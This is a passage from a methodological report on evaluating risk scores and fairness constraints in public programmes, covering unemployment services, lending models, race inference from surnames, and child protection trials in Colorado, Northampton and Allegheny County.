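The Swiss results come from 2003 records, and newer data on the programmes are less encouraging. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, studied people who became unemployed between January 2014 and June 2015. Among citizens and permanent residents, training courses such as language and computer classes had no significant effect on employment or earnings in the third year. Basic courses, such as job application training, had a negative effect. Only a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who accept jobs paying less than their benefits, had a positive average effect, and it was small.

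Zezulka and Genin's simulation kept each programme at its existing size and forecast a fall of 2.8 points in long-term unemployment. In the newer study, Mascolo and colleagues also tried to assign people to programmes better without changing programme sizes, and this did not improve outcomes. The two studies measure different things, since long-term unemployment concerns the first year and Mascolo and colleagues looked at the third. Part of the difference in results may be that Mascolo and colleagues used short decision rules that a caseworker could follow, while the simulation could choose separately for each person.

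The simulation probably overstates the gain from its best-programme version as well. It seems to use the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to calculate the result, and the best of several uncertain estimates is usually too optimistic.

Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual effects. The margins of error they report for the average effects are also implausibly narrow. For vocational training the standard error is 0.06 points, although only 858 people in the full sample took it. In a group that size, the long-term unemployment rate has a margin of error of about three points either way from chance alone. The estimated effects of computer courses and vocational training are so large that both programmes probably do help. The rise in the gender gap from 3.9 to 4.1 points is much too small to rely on, although the comparison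 between the scores is more reliable because it uses the same people and the same estimated effects.

Errors in the estimated effects can also create a gap that the forecast does not show. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes the gap in predicted benefit from the gap in true outcomes under the same allocation. Suppose an agency gives 100 course places to each of two groups of 1,000 people and predicts that a place cuts the risk of unemployment by ten percentage points in both groups. The forecast is that each group's unemployment rate will fall by one point. If the course works as predicted in one group but only half as well in the other, the second group's rate will fall by half a point, although the agency had predicted equal benefits.

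Results may not carry over to other countries. About 15% of unemployment spells in the German records used by *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) lasted over a year, compared with 41% in the Swiss simulation. Part of that difference comes from how the Swiss study counted, but an agency elsewhere would still need to estimate its own rates and effects.

Zezulka and Genin cite a simulation by Scher and colleagues (2023) of how profiling changes jobseekers' skills over time, a kind of feedback that their own formula leaves out. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) also uses Swiss unemployment data but focuses on fairness in the assignments themselves and on rules that staff can understand. Zezulka and Genin now consider the risk score unnecessary and suggest looking directly for the allocation that gives the best distribution of outcomes.

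### When a constraint helps

An earlier result shows that fairness constraints can have any effect on outcomes, good or bad. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to people above a credit-score cut-off. A borrower who repays gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

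where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the average change in score for a borrower who starts at x.

A hypothetical bank serves 100 people in group A and 400 in group B. In group A, 20 people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 80 have a 50% chance. In group B, 240 people have a 90% chance and 160 have a 50% chance. Repaying raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the score by 35 points on average for someone with a 90% chance of repaying and lowers it by 25 for someone with a 50% chance. The bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default.

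If the bank is free to choose, it lends only to the people with a 90% chance of repaying, and group A's average score rises by 7 points. If it must lend to the same share of each group, its most profitable choice is to lend to 60% of each. Group A then gets 40 more loans, all of them to people likely to lose by borrowing, and its average score falls by 3 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal lending rates and equal recall can each improve a group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it. In some settings, equal lending rates harm a group when equal recall would not. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may do little to raise it. Their results on credit-score data from 2003 were consistent with the theory.

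The harm in this model comes from selecting people for something that hurts them. A jobseeker who gets a useless course loses less than a borrower who defaults, but the Swiss job search programmes show that public services can also do harm. The model also assumes that the effect of a loan at each score is known. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) criticises this assumption and proposes a method that does not require knowing the exact relationship between decisions and outcomes, as long as the agency can measure the outcomes.

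Liu and colleagues also found that constraints are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. The same reasoning applies when a public programme uses a biased label. The hospital score that used cost as a proxy for illness ranked Black patients too low, so a rule requiring more equal selection would have moved sicker patients into the programme.

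The forecasting formula cannot reveal this problem because it relies on the same records, so the agency has to check the label before it runs the forecast. In the office whose label is "still registered as unemployed", many women might stop registering without finding work. The records might then show 35% of women and 40% of men in long-term unemployment when the true figure for women is 44%. The forecast would show a gap in women's favour and count against a constraint that gave women more places, although that constraint would help close the real gap.

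A fairness constraint can also help when a high score brings a penalty. In the Swiss data, if an office refused training to everyone with a score above 0.5 because it considered them hopeless cases, the share of women refused would be 11.6 percentage points higher than the share of men. With the equal-opportunity score, the difference would be 1.9 points. The constraint did not help in the simulation when high-risk people were only moved down the list. Under the Austrian rule, it widened the gender gap from 3.4 points to 3.9.

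In their slides, Genin and Zezulka imagine researchers building an unemployment score while politicians are still debating whether to adopt the Flemish or the Austrian approach. Nobody yet knows which errors would harm women. The researchers could still run the forecast under each policy, with and without the constraint, and give the politicians all four results.

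## Measuring the programme's effect on each group

A forecast relies on effects estimated from old records, and these estimates can be wrong or out of date, as the two Swiss studies showed. Once the programme is running, the agency can measure its effects directly. It has to decide which effect to measure, choose a study design, and check that it can follow enough people to estimate the effect for each group.

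### Decide which effect to measure

The agency needs to know the treatment effect in each group and the difference between the two effects, which is called the differential impact. In the two-group example, eight of the 120 people in group A who received an offer found work because of it, which cut unemployment among them by 6.7 percentage points. In group B, 12 of 60 found work because of the offer, a cut of 20 points. The differential impact is therefore 13.3 points in group B's favour.

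The agency multiplies each group's effect by the share of the group that got an offer. This gives 0.8 points in group A (12% × 6.7) and 1.2 points in group B (6% × 20), and the difference accounts for the 0.4-point rise in the outcome gap.

The cuts of 6.7 and 20 points are intent-to-treat effects. Dividing them by take-up gives the effect on participants, which is 13.3 points in group A and 26.7 in group B. The course has twice the effect on participants in group B, and the offer has three times the effect because group B also accepts more often. The division is valid only if an offer does nothing for people who decline it and nobody takes the course without one.

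Take-up can differ widely between groups. The Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to find people likely to lose their homes, phones them, and offers four to six months of casework and an average of $6,469 in financial help. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which staff tried to contact 1,620 people and enrolled 335. Its figures imply that about 28% of the Black people on the list enrolled, compared with 16% of the Latino people. If the service prevented ten in every 100 participants in each group from losing their homes, the offer would do the same for 2.8 in every 100 Black people on the list and 1.6 in every 100 Latino people. An agency could not tell from the effect of the offer alone that the service worked equally well for both groups.

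The effect of the service is also different from the effect of giving staff a score, which could add almost nothing even if the service is excellent. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented office would have picked 120 of the same 180 people without a score. The score then changes who gets the other 60 places. If seven of the 60 people it brings in find work because of the course, and four of the 60 it pushes out would have done so, the score leads to three extra jobs.

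Agencies that want to know why a score had the effect it did must record what staff did with it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a dropout risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large-scale evaluation of the system, using nearly a decade of data. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state kept no systematic record of the help schools gave in response to the scores. Without that record, an evaluator who finds a weak effect cannot tell whether the help failed or pupils never got any.

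### Draw lots when places are short

If a programme has more eligible people than places, the agency can choose among them by lottery. Winners and losers are then alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded, so any later difference in their outcomes is due to the offer or to chance.

Los Angeles started such a trial in February 2023. The unit contacts people picked at random from the model's high-risk list and does not contact the others. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* describes the aim as finding out whether referral to the unit reduces homelessness, an intent-to-treat effect. The unit also randomly assigns participants a smaller or larger budget, so the trial can compare two versions of the service.

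A lottery among people on the high-risk list shows what the offer does for them, but not whether the model chose the right people, since nobody further down gets an offer. It also misses displacement unless the agency randomises whole areas, as the French counselling trial did. The comparison becomes unreliable if the agency loses track of some people, for example because those who went without help are more likely to leave the county and drop out of its records. If this happens more in one group than another, it can create a false differential impact or hide a real one.

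To get results by group, the agency should draw lots separately within each group, so that half of each group wins. It also needs to record group membership before the draw. If caseworkers ask about ethnicity only when people enrol, the agency will not know the ethnicity of anyone in the comparison group.

### Randomise who sees the score

An agency can measure the effect of the score by showing it to staff in some cases and withholding it in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release people who have been arrested. The Public Safety Assessment scores each person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the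 case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not manipulate them.

In 1,891 cases from the first year, the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people went on to do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score and concludes that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate.

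This design measures the effect of making a score available, including how staff use or ignore it, but not the effect of the service (or, in this case, of cash bail). It can understate the effect of the score, because a judge who learns from the even-numbered cases which facts predict a missed hearing may also use those facts in the odd-numbered ones. A trial with a single judge also provides little evidence about how other judges would react.

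Repeat cases cause another problem. If each new case is randomised separately, families who return often will eventually have a case with the score, and the comparison group shrinks to people who rarely return. In their child protection trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) therefore randomised by household, and children kept their original assignment if they were reported again. The researchers also collected statewide hospital records in case families moved.

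### Compare people on either side of the cut-off

An agency that won't use a lottery may still have a strict cut-off. People just above it get an offer and people just below it do not, although their risks are almost the same. The size of any jump in outcomes at the cut-off is an estimate of the offer's effect. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, not to those at the highest risk. It uses only a small part of the data, which is a particular problem for small groups. If the agency sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, the design measures the programme's effect on each group at a different level of risk, so a difference in effect may be due to risk rather than group membership. The comparison also fails if staff change what they enter in the records to move people over the cut-off.

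Repeated scoring creates a less obvious problem. Suppose a hospital scores patients several times and alerts a doctor whenever a score crosses the threshold. An analyst might sort patients by their highest score, since this shows who had an alert. But the care that follows an early alert can change later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works through a simplified case with two scores per patient. If early care lowers a second score that would have been very high, the patient's highest score can stay just above the threshold, so the group just above it contains sicker patients than the group just below.

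In one of Hait's examples, an alert cuts the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points for everyone. Early care raises patients' later scores as often as it lowers them. Comparing patients on either side of the threshold then shows a risk of 35% just below it and 36% just above it, so a helpful alert appears harmful. Following more patients or looking closer to the threshold would not remove the error. The standard check for a suspicious pile-up of people on one side does not detect it because the upward and downward changes cancel out.

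An employment office that rescores its jobseekers every month could make the same mistake. As a benchmark, Hait suggests sorting people by their first score, before any help has affected it, and accounting for those who get help later. This recovers the true effect if early and late help work equally well.

### Phase the programme in

An agency that intends to serve everyone but cannot start everywhere at once can draw lots to decide which offices start first. The offices still waiting serve as the comparison until they join. In medicine this is called a stepped-wedge trial.

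An analysis can mislead if it assumes that the programme has its full effect from the first day. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) warn in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that when an effect changes over time, the wrong analysis can even give an estimate with the opposite sign to the true effect. Suppose two offices introduce a course a month apart. The course raises the share of jobseekers in work by 2 percentage points in its first month and, as staff gain experience, by 10 in its second.

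| Gain from the course, in points | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 (starts in month 2) | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Office 2 (starts in month 3) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 8 |

If we assume that the course has a constant effect, months 1 and 3 serve as the baseline, because in each of those months both offices have the course or neither does. Employment in those months is on average 4 points higher in office 1 than in office 2. In month 2, when only office 1 has the course, it is 2 points higher. The estimated effect of the course is therefore a 2-point drop in employment, although the course helped in both offices.

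If the effect probably changes as offices gain experience, the agency can estimate a separate effect for each month since an office started. But effects can also change with the calendar, for instance in a recession, and Lee and colleagues show that an analysis designed for one kind of change can give badly misleading results when the other occurs. The agency should therefore decide in advance which kind it expects. Phasing is also a poor way to compare groups if members of one group live mostly near a few offices, because the evaluator cannot separate the effect of group membership from that of the office.

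### Compare records if nothing else is possible

The weakest design compares people who received the service with people who did not and adjusts for differences in their records. Blackwell and colleagues did this for the Los Angeles pilot, comparing the 335 people who enrolled with the 1,285 who did not. They adjusted for race, sex, age, area, health, benefits, arrests and earlier homelessness. Over 18 months, 1.8% of the enrolled group used street outreach or interim housing, compared with an adjusted 6.2% of the others, a 71% reduction. However, that 1.8% is only six people. On a broader measure, any record of homelessness, the rates were 26.6% and 30.9%, and the difference was not significant.

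The enrolled group also had 42% fewer arrests and 43% fewer mental health crises. But its members already had fewer of both before the pilot, so Blackwell and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed in ways that were not recorded. Someone facing eviction, for example, may be harder to reach by phone and more likely to become homeless. The enrolled group would then do better even if the programme did nothing. Any agency can check whether the groups already differed before the service, though finding no difference does not prove that the adjustment worked.

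The unit assigned people to case managers largely at random, and some managers were better than others at enrolling people. Those assigned to managers with higher enrolment rates had better outcomes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of enrolling, because those managers also delivered the service and may have been better at that too.

Comparing groups is also risky because people in different groups may have different reasons for not enrolling. If evictions kept many Latino people but few Black people from answering the phone, the adjusted comparison would overstate the benefit to Latino people.

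### Work out how many people the study needs

A study can be well designed and still too small. Suppose a lottery gives half of N people an offer. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated effect typically falls from the true one by chance, is 2σ/√N, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a study to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect of size d, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for N, with z = 2.8, gives

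N = 4σ²z²/d²

If a course cuts unemployment from 40% to 35%, the average rate is 37.5%, σ² is 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234, and d is 0.05. The study then needs about 2,900 people.

A difference between two groups' effects is harder to detect, because each effect comes from only part of the sample and the errors in both add up. If s is the smaller group's share of the sample, the agency has to multiply N by

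1/s + 1/(1 − s)

This is 4 when the groups are of equal size and 26 when one of them is 4% of the sample.

| What the study should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An overall effect of 5 points | 2,900 |
| A 5-point difference between two equal groups | 11,700 |
| A 5-point difference, smaller group 20% of the sample | 18,300 |
| A 5-point difference, smaller group 4% of the sample | 76,000 |
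| A 2.5-point difference between two equal groups | 47,000 |

The Colorado child protection trial had 4,681 children, of whom about 4% were Black.

Judging by the third and fourth rows, the agency could save money by recruiting more of the small group. The study of 76,000 people would include about 3,000 of its members. If the agency can find 3,700 and raise their share to 20%, it needs fewer than 15,000 other people, because recruiting more of the majority helps very little.

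Low take-up, by contrast, increases the number of people an evaluation needs. If 35% of people accept the offer and the course cuts unemployment among them by 5 points, the offer cuts unemployment by only 1.75 points among everyone offered a place. The number of people needed to detect the overall effect then rises from 2,900 to about 24,000. Los Angeles has this problem. About 65% of the people it contacts do not enrol, so the evaluators need about 1,000 people who do, and then 18 months to follow them. They do not expect results before 2027.

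*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that the calculation can also start from the sample an agency has and give the smallest effect the study is likely to detect. If the invented office drew lots for its 180 places among 240 people in group A and 120 in group B, it could expect to detect an overall effect of at least 14 points and a difference between the groups of at least 30 points. The true difference in the example is 13.3 points, so the office would have to run the lottery for about five years to detect it.

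### Do not read "no significant difference" as equality

Evaluations often report that an effect "did not differ significantly" by race or sex. Suppose a study of 2,900 people in two equal groups finds an estimated effect of 6 points in one group and 4 in the other. The 2-point difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −5 to 9 points. A 9-point difference would mean that nearly all the benefit goes to one group.

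In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting a programme's overall effect. If the study compares two groups of the same size, and the difference between them is half as large as the overall effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting that difference. Studies that do detect it will overestimate it by a factor of more than three on average. These results depend on how much the effect varies between groups. If the service benefits one group and does nothing for the other, the study needs no more people to find the difference than to find the overall effect.

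The agency should therefore publish each group's estimated effect and the difference between the two effects, all with intervals. To claim that the service works equally well for both groups, it first has to say how large a difference would matter. For example, it might decide before the study that a difference under 3 points is too small to change the programme, and claim equality only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3. Even if the estimated difference were zero, the study would need about 16,000 people to get an interval that narrow.

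A Bayesian analysis can give a useful answer with fewer people. It starts from a stated assumption about how large the difference is likely to be and updates it with the data. Suppose the office assumes that the difference is probably small, and represents this with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. It would put the chance of a difference of more than 3 points in either direction at 23% before the study, and at 16% after seeing an estimate of 2 points from 2,900 people. This answers the agency's question, but the answer depends mostly on the starting assumption. The office should publish that assumption and show how the result changes under others.

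Pooling studies is the most reliable way to learn more. If four offices each ran the 2,900-person study, averaging the differences found within each office would halve the standard error. The offices would need to agree beforehand on the outcome and the group definitions. The average can mislead if they offer different courses. Even then, pooling would help show whether a surprising result, such as the larger effect on men in the French counselling trial, occurs elsewhere.

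### Limit the number of groups, but not to one characteristic at a time

The more groups an agency compares, the more differences it will find by chance. If a service works equally well for everyone and the agency runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. It can lower the threshold for each test to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), but this nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a given difference. Naming the few most important comparisons in advance requires no extra data. The agency can still look at the others, provided it labels them as tentative findings to check in later data.

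Looking at one characteristic at a time also has a drawback, as the counts published by Imai and colleagues show. The table gives the share of people whom the judge required to pay cash bail instead of signing a promise to return to court.

| Group | Cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% |
| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% |
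| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% |

Among all non-white people, the score made a difference of only one point (27.3% against 26.3%). Among all women, the difference was 4.7 points (20.9% against 16.2%), which is not statistically significant. Almost all of the change among women came from non-white women, whose rate fell by 13 points.

That fall would pass the usual significance test on its own, but it is the largest of four comparisons and would not pass a test that allowed for the other three. It also rests on 23 women who had to pay bail, 17 without the score and six with it. Imai and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive. They found that the score may have led to more lenient decisions for women at every risk level and stricter ones for men with high scores, widening an existing gap between the sexes. They also found that it had little effect on racial differences.

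Estimates for small groups can be somewhat more precise if the analysis adjusts for characteristics recorded before the lottery, as *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) recommends. If those characteristics explain a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the study needs about a fifth fewer people for the same precision. The paper also warns that tests for different subgroups may not be independent, because several of them can use the same adjustment model.

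Machine learning can search for varying effects without naming the groups first. One common method, the causal forest, repeatedly splits people by their recorded characteristics to separate those who gain a lot from those who gain little. It will find such splits even in random noise, so the evaluator has to find the pattern in one part of the data and measure it in another. Kallus and Zhou (2019) did this in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, using a French trial of job training for about 7,950 people. They estimated effects on a random half, checked them on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the data. Dividing the data makes the estimates less likely to reflect noise, but it leaves fewer people to measure each effect.

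### Fill in missing race and ethnicity with care

Many agencies have no record of people's race or ethnicity, and the law bars some from collecting it. In the Colorado trial, the records lacked ethnicity for 34% of the children. In the United States, analysts often infer race from names and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a census table of surnames by race with the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. For each race, the analyst multiplies its share of the population by the share of its members who have the surname and the share who live in the neighbourhood.

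Suppose group A is 20% of the population and group B is 80%. Suppose also that 0.6% of group A and 0.1% of group B have a particular surname, and that 1% of group A and 0.5% of group B live in a particular neighbourhood. Multiplying the three percentages for each group gives 0.000012 for group A and 0.000004 for group B, so a person with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has a 75% chance of belonging to group A.

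BISG assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) shows that they are related, which leads to systematic errors, and uses voter registration lists to improve the predictions. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census surname files also leave out many minority surnames, and that the resulting errors are strongly correlated with race. Few places outside the United States have the tables that BISG needs. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that works without a table of names by race.

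Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong gap between groups. One approach assigns each person to their most likely group, which produces errors whose direction is hard to predict. The other counts a person with a 75% chance of being in group A as three quarters of a member of group A and one quarter of a member of group B, which usually makes the gap look too small. For example, 100 people might share a surname and neighbourhood, with 50 from each group. If 30 people in group A and ten in group B are out of work, an analyst who counts each person as half a member of each group would estimate an unemployment rate of 40% for both, but the true rates are 60% in group A and 20% in group B.

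McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, measured the error using North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The rates at which White and Black voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method based on BISG estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and their own method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, neighbourhood and other recorded characteristics, and uses the variation between surnames to estimate how the outcome differs by race.

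That assumption fails where people discriminate by name, as a landlord or employer reading an application might. McCartan and colleagues identify this as the main exception. The assumption can also fail when a category is too broad. "Asian", for example, covers people of Indian and Chinese descent, whose surnames, incomes and places of residence differ.

The same blurring affects a trial. If the course cuts unemployment by 10 points in group A and not at all in group B, the trial will show a 5-point effect for both groups in a mixed neighbourhood like the one above. An evaluator using inferred race will therefore tend to understate the difference in effect between groups, and a finding of no difference is even weaker evidence of equality than usual. Asking people their race before the lottery avoids these errors for those who answer.

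### Why nobody can list the people who benefited

Nobody can observe a person's outcome both with and without a service, so even a trial cannot show which members of a group benefited. Kallus and Zhou divide people into four types: those who would find work only with the training, only without it, either way, or not at all.

Suppose that in a trial, 60% of people offered training find work, compared with 50% of those not offered it. The training may have helped 10% of people and harmed no one, or it may have helped 30% and harmed 20%, for example by keeping them from applying for jobs. The trial's results would be the same in both cases.

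This matters to an agency that gives places to the people it expects to gain most and wants to audit that rule. It would like to know recall among those who benefit: of the people in each group whom the training would help, what share got a place? Kallus and Zhou prove that trial data alone cannot answer this, however many people the trial has. If the agency assumes that the training harms nobody, however, recall among those who benefit becomes

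(share of the group selected × average effect among those selected) ÷ average effect in the whole group

Suppose the rule selects 30% of group A. Training raises employment by an average of 20 percentage points among the people selected and would raise it by 5 points among the rest. Training the whole group would raise its employment by 9.5 points, of which 6 come from the people selected, so recall is 63%. The rule also selects 30% of group B, where the effect is 15 points for the people selected and 5 for the rest, so recall is 56%.

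The no-harm assumption is reasonable for many services that simply add something, but nobody can test it. The Swiss job search programmes appeared to make long-term unemployment more likely, which is a reason to doubt the assumption for job programmes. Kallus and Zhou therefore calculate how much recall could change if the training harmed up to a given share of the people with each set of characteristics. If that share is 5%, recall is between 46% and 68% in group A and between 39% and 63% in group B. Group A's recall could then be 29 points higher than group B's or 17 points lower.

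Kallus and Zhou applied the method to the French trial, using a hypothetical rule that gives training to the people with the largest estimated effects. Training raised the employment measure by only 2.3 points on average, so few people could have benefited and the ranges were wide. They found little or no difference in recall by nationality or sex. Older jobseekers who would have benefited appeared up to ten points less likely to get a place than those under 26. Among people who would not have benefited, men appeared more likely than women to get a place.

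## What trials in child protection found for each group

Researchers have measured how risk scores affect outcomes for each group most directly in child protection. In at least three randomised trials in the United States, staff received a risk score for some cases but not for others. Other studies compared decisions before and after a score's launch.

### What a screening decision is

US child protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year, according to Grimon and Mills. Many callers are teachers, doctors or police officers, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect. Agencies cannot visit every family, so staff make a screening decision, often within minutes, about which reports to investigate. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five people discuss each report and select about 30% of the children for investigation. An investigator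 then visits the home and may offer services or, in extreme cases, place the child in foster care. If the team decides against investigating, the family often never learns of the report.

Failing to identify a child in danger can be fatal. In California, most children whom investigators first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated. But investigations also do harm. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes needless investigations as burdensome and often stigmatising. A parent whom investigators find responsible can also be put on a state register that bars them from certain jobs.

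An investigation can therefore be partly a benefit and partly a punishment. A fall in one group's investigation rate could mean less intrusion or less protection, so researchers must also measure what happens to the children to know which it is.

### Hospital visits in Colorado

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. For a randomly chosen set of households, staff could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use race or the current allegation, and staff judged the allegation themselves. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

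Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, and averaged them into a harm index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the agency removed than for other children. Injury admissions fell from 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, or 21% (p = 0.068).

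They registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index that combines them. All six fell, though none significantly at the 5% level, so the headline result depends on the index. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results.

Without the score, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than among other children. Low-income means the family received food assistance. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group's harm index was than everyone else's, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

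| Group | Children | Gap without the score | Gap with the score | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.23 (−0.97 to 0.51) |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.15 (−0.37 to 0.07) |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.01) |
| Low-income | 2,977 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) |

Each gap shrank by more than half, but the interval for every reduction includes zero. For Black children, the data are compatible with the gap reversing or more than doubling. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the four reductions were highly significant when tested together. Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in their use of statistical software and now say the reductions cannot be distinguished from zero.

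They also ran a Bayesian analysis, in which they initially treated any effect of the score on each gap, from −200% to +200%, as equally likely. On that assumption, they conclude that the score probably did not widen the gaps for Hispanic, female and low-income children, but they urge more caution in drawing that conclusion for Black children.

### Investigations of Black children in Colorado

Staff who had the score chose different children to investigate, but not more of them. The children they did not choose had less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the comparison group (0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). Investigators found injuries in 11% of investigated children when staff had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the difference probably comes from which families staff chose.

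Grimon and Mills split the children at the median score. Their main regression implies that when staff did not have the score, they investigated Black children roughly 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black children, low scores | 69% | 32% |
| Other children, low scores | 27% | 30% |
| Black children, high scores | 43% | 41% |
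| Other children, high scores | 32% | 31% |

(The text of the paper puts the first gap at 60 points, but the regression gives 43.)

Nearly all the change came from low-scoring Black children. The result is uncertain because some of these groups contained as few as 23 Black children. A rate measured on 23 children has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, before accounting for siblings, whom the agency investigates together. Staff without the score also investigated low-scoring Black children more often than high-scoring ones, which is odd and may be due to chance.

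The fall was smaller and not significant in Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis, which uses the full range of scores instead of a split at the median. It was also smaller and not significant when they used hospital records as well as agency records to identify Black children. They found no significant rise in harm among low-scoring Black children, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

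Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did on their own, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for either group. Gaps in investigation rates were smaller when staff had the score than they would have been with the score alone, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated.

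### Northampton County

The second trial tested a score at a later stage. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided services to more of them, while little changed for lower-risk cases. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

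They found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. How reassuring this is depends on how small a difference the trial could have detected. If half the referrals involved Black children and 5% of children went into foster care, the smallest difference a trial of this size could reliably detect between the score's effects on Black children and on other children would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is most of the placement rate.

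The Northampton score increased intervention for high-scoring children, whereas Colorado's staff did not investigate such children more often. The fall in later reports suggests that the added intervention protected some children, but part of the fall could come from foster placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

### Before and after in Allegheny County

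Only 170 children in the Colorado trial were Black. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, about half of all reports involve a Black child. The county has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff choose which reports of neglect to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse.

Staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and there is a child of 16 or under, the tool shows a high-risk notice instead of the number. Staff then investigate by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. For families with low scores and no young children, the tool recommends no investigation, and staff can overrule it without approval.

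Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the launch. They counted a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child. They assumed that the gap between Black and white reports would have stayed the same without the tool. To check the removal results, they used abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, as a comparison group.

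| Gap between Black and white reports | Before | Change after the launch (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 (−4.8 to −1.9) |
| Share investigated, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 (−4.6 to −1.6) |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 (−2.5 to −1.3) |
| Child removed within three months, measured against abuse reports | 3.5 points | −1.7 (−3.5 to 0.1) |

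These intervals are much narrower than Colorado's, but the comparison is weaker because anything else that changed the treatment of Black and white families around 2016 would be counted as an effect of the tool. The estimate in the last row is the best protected against this problem, and its interval just includes zero.

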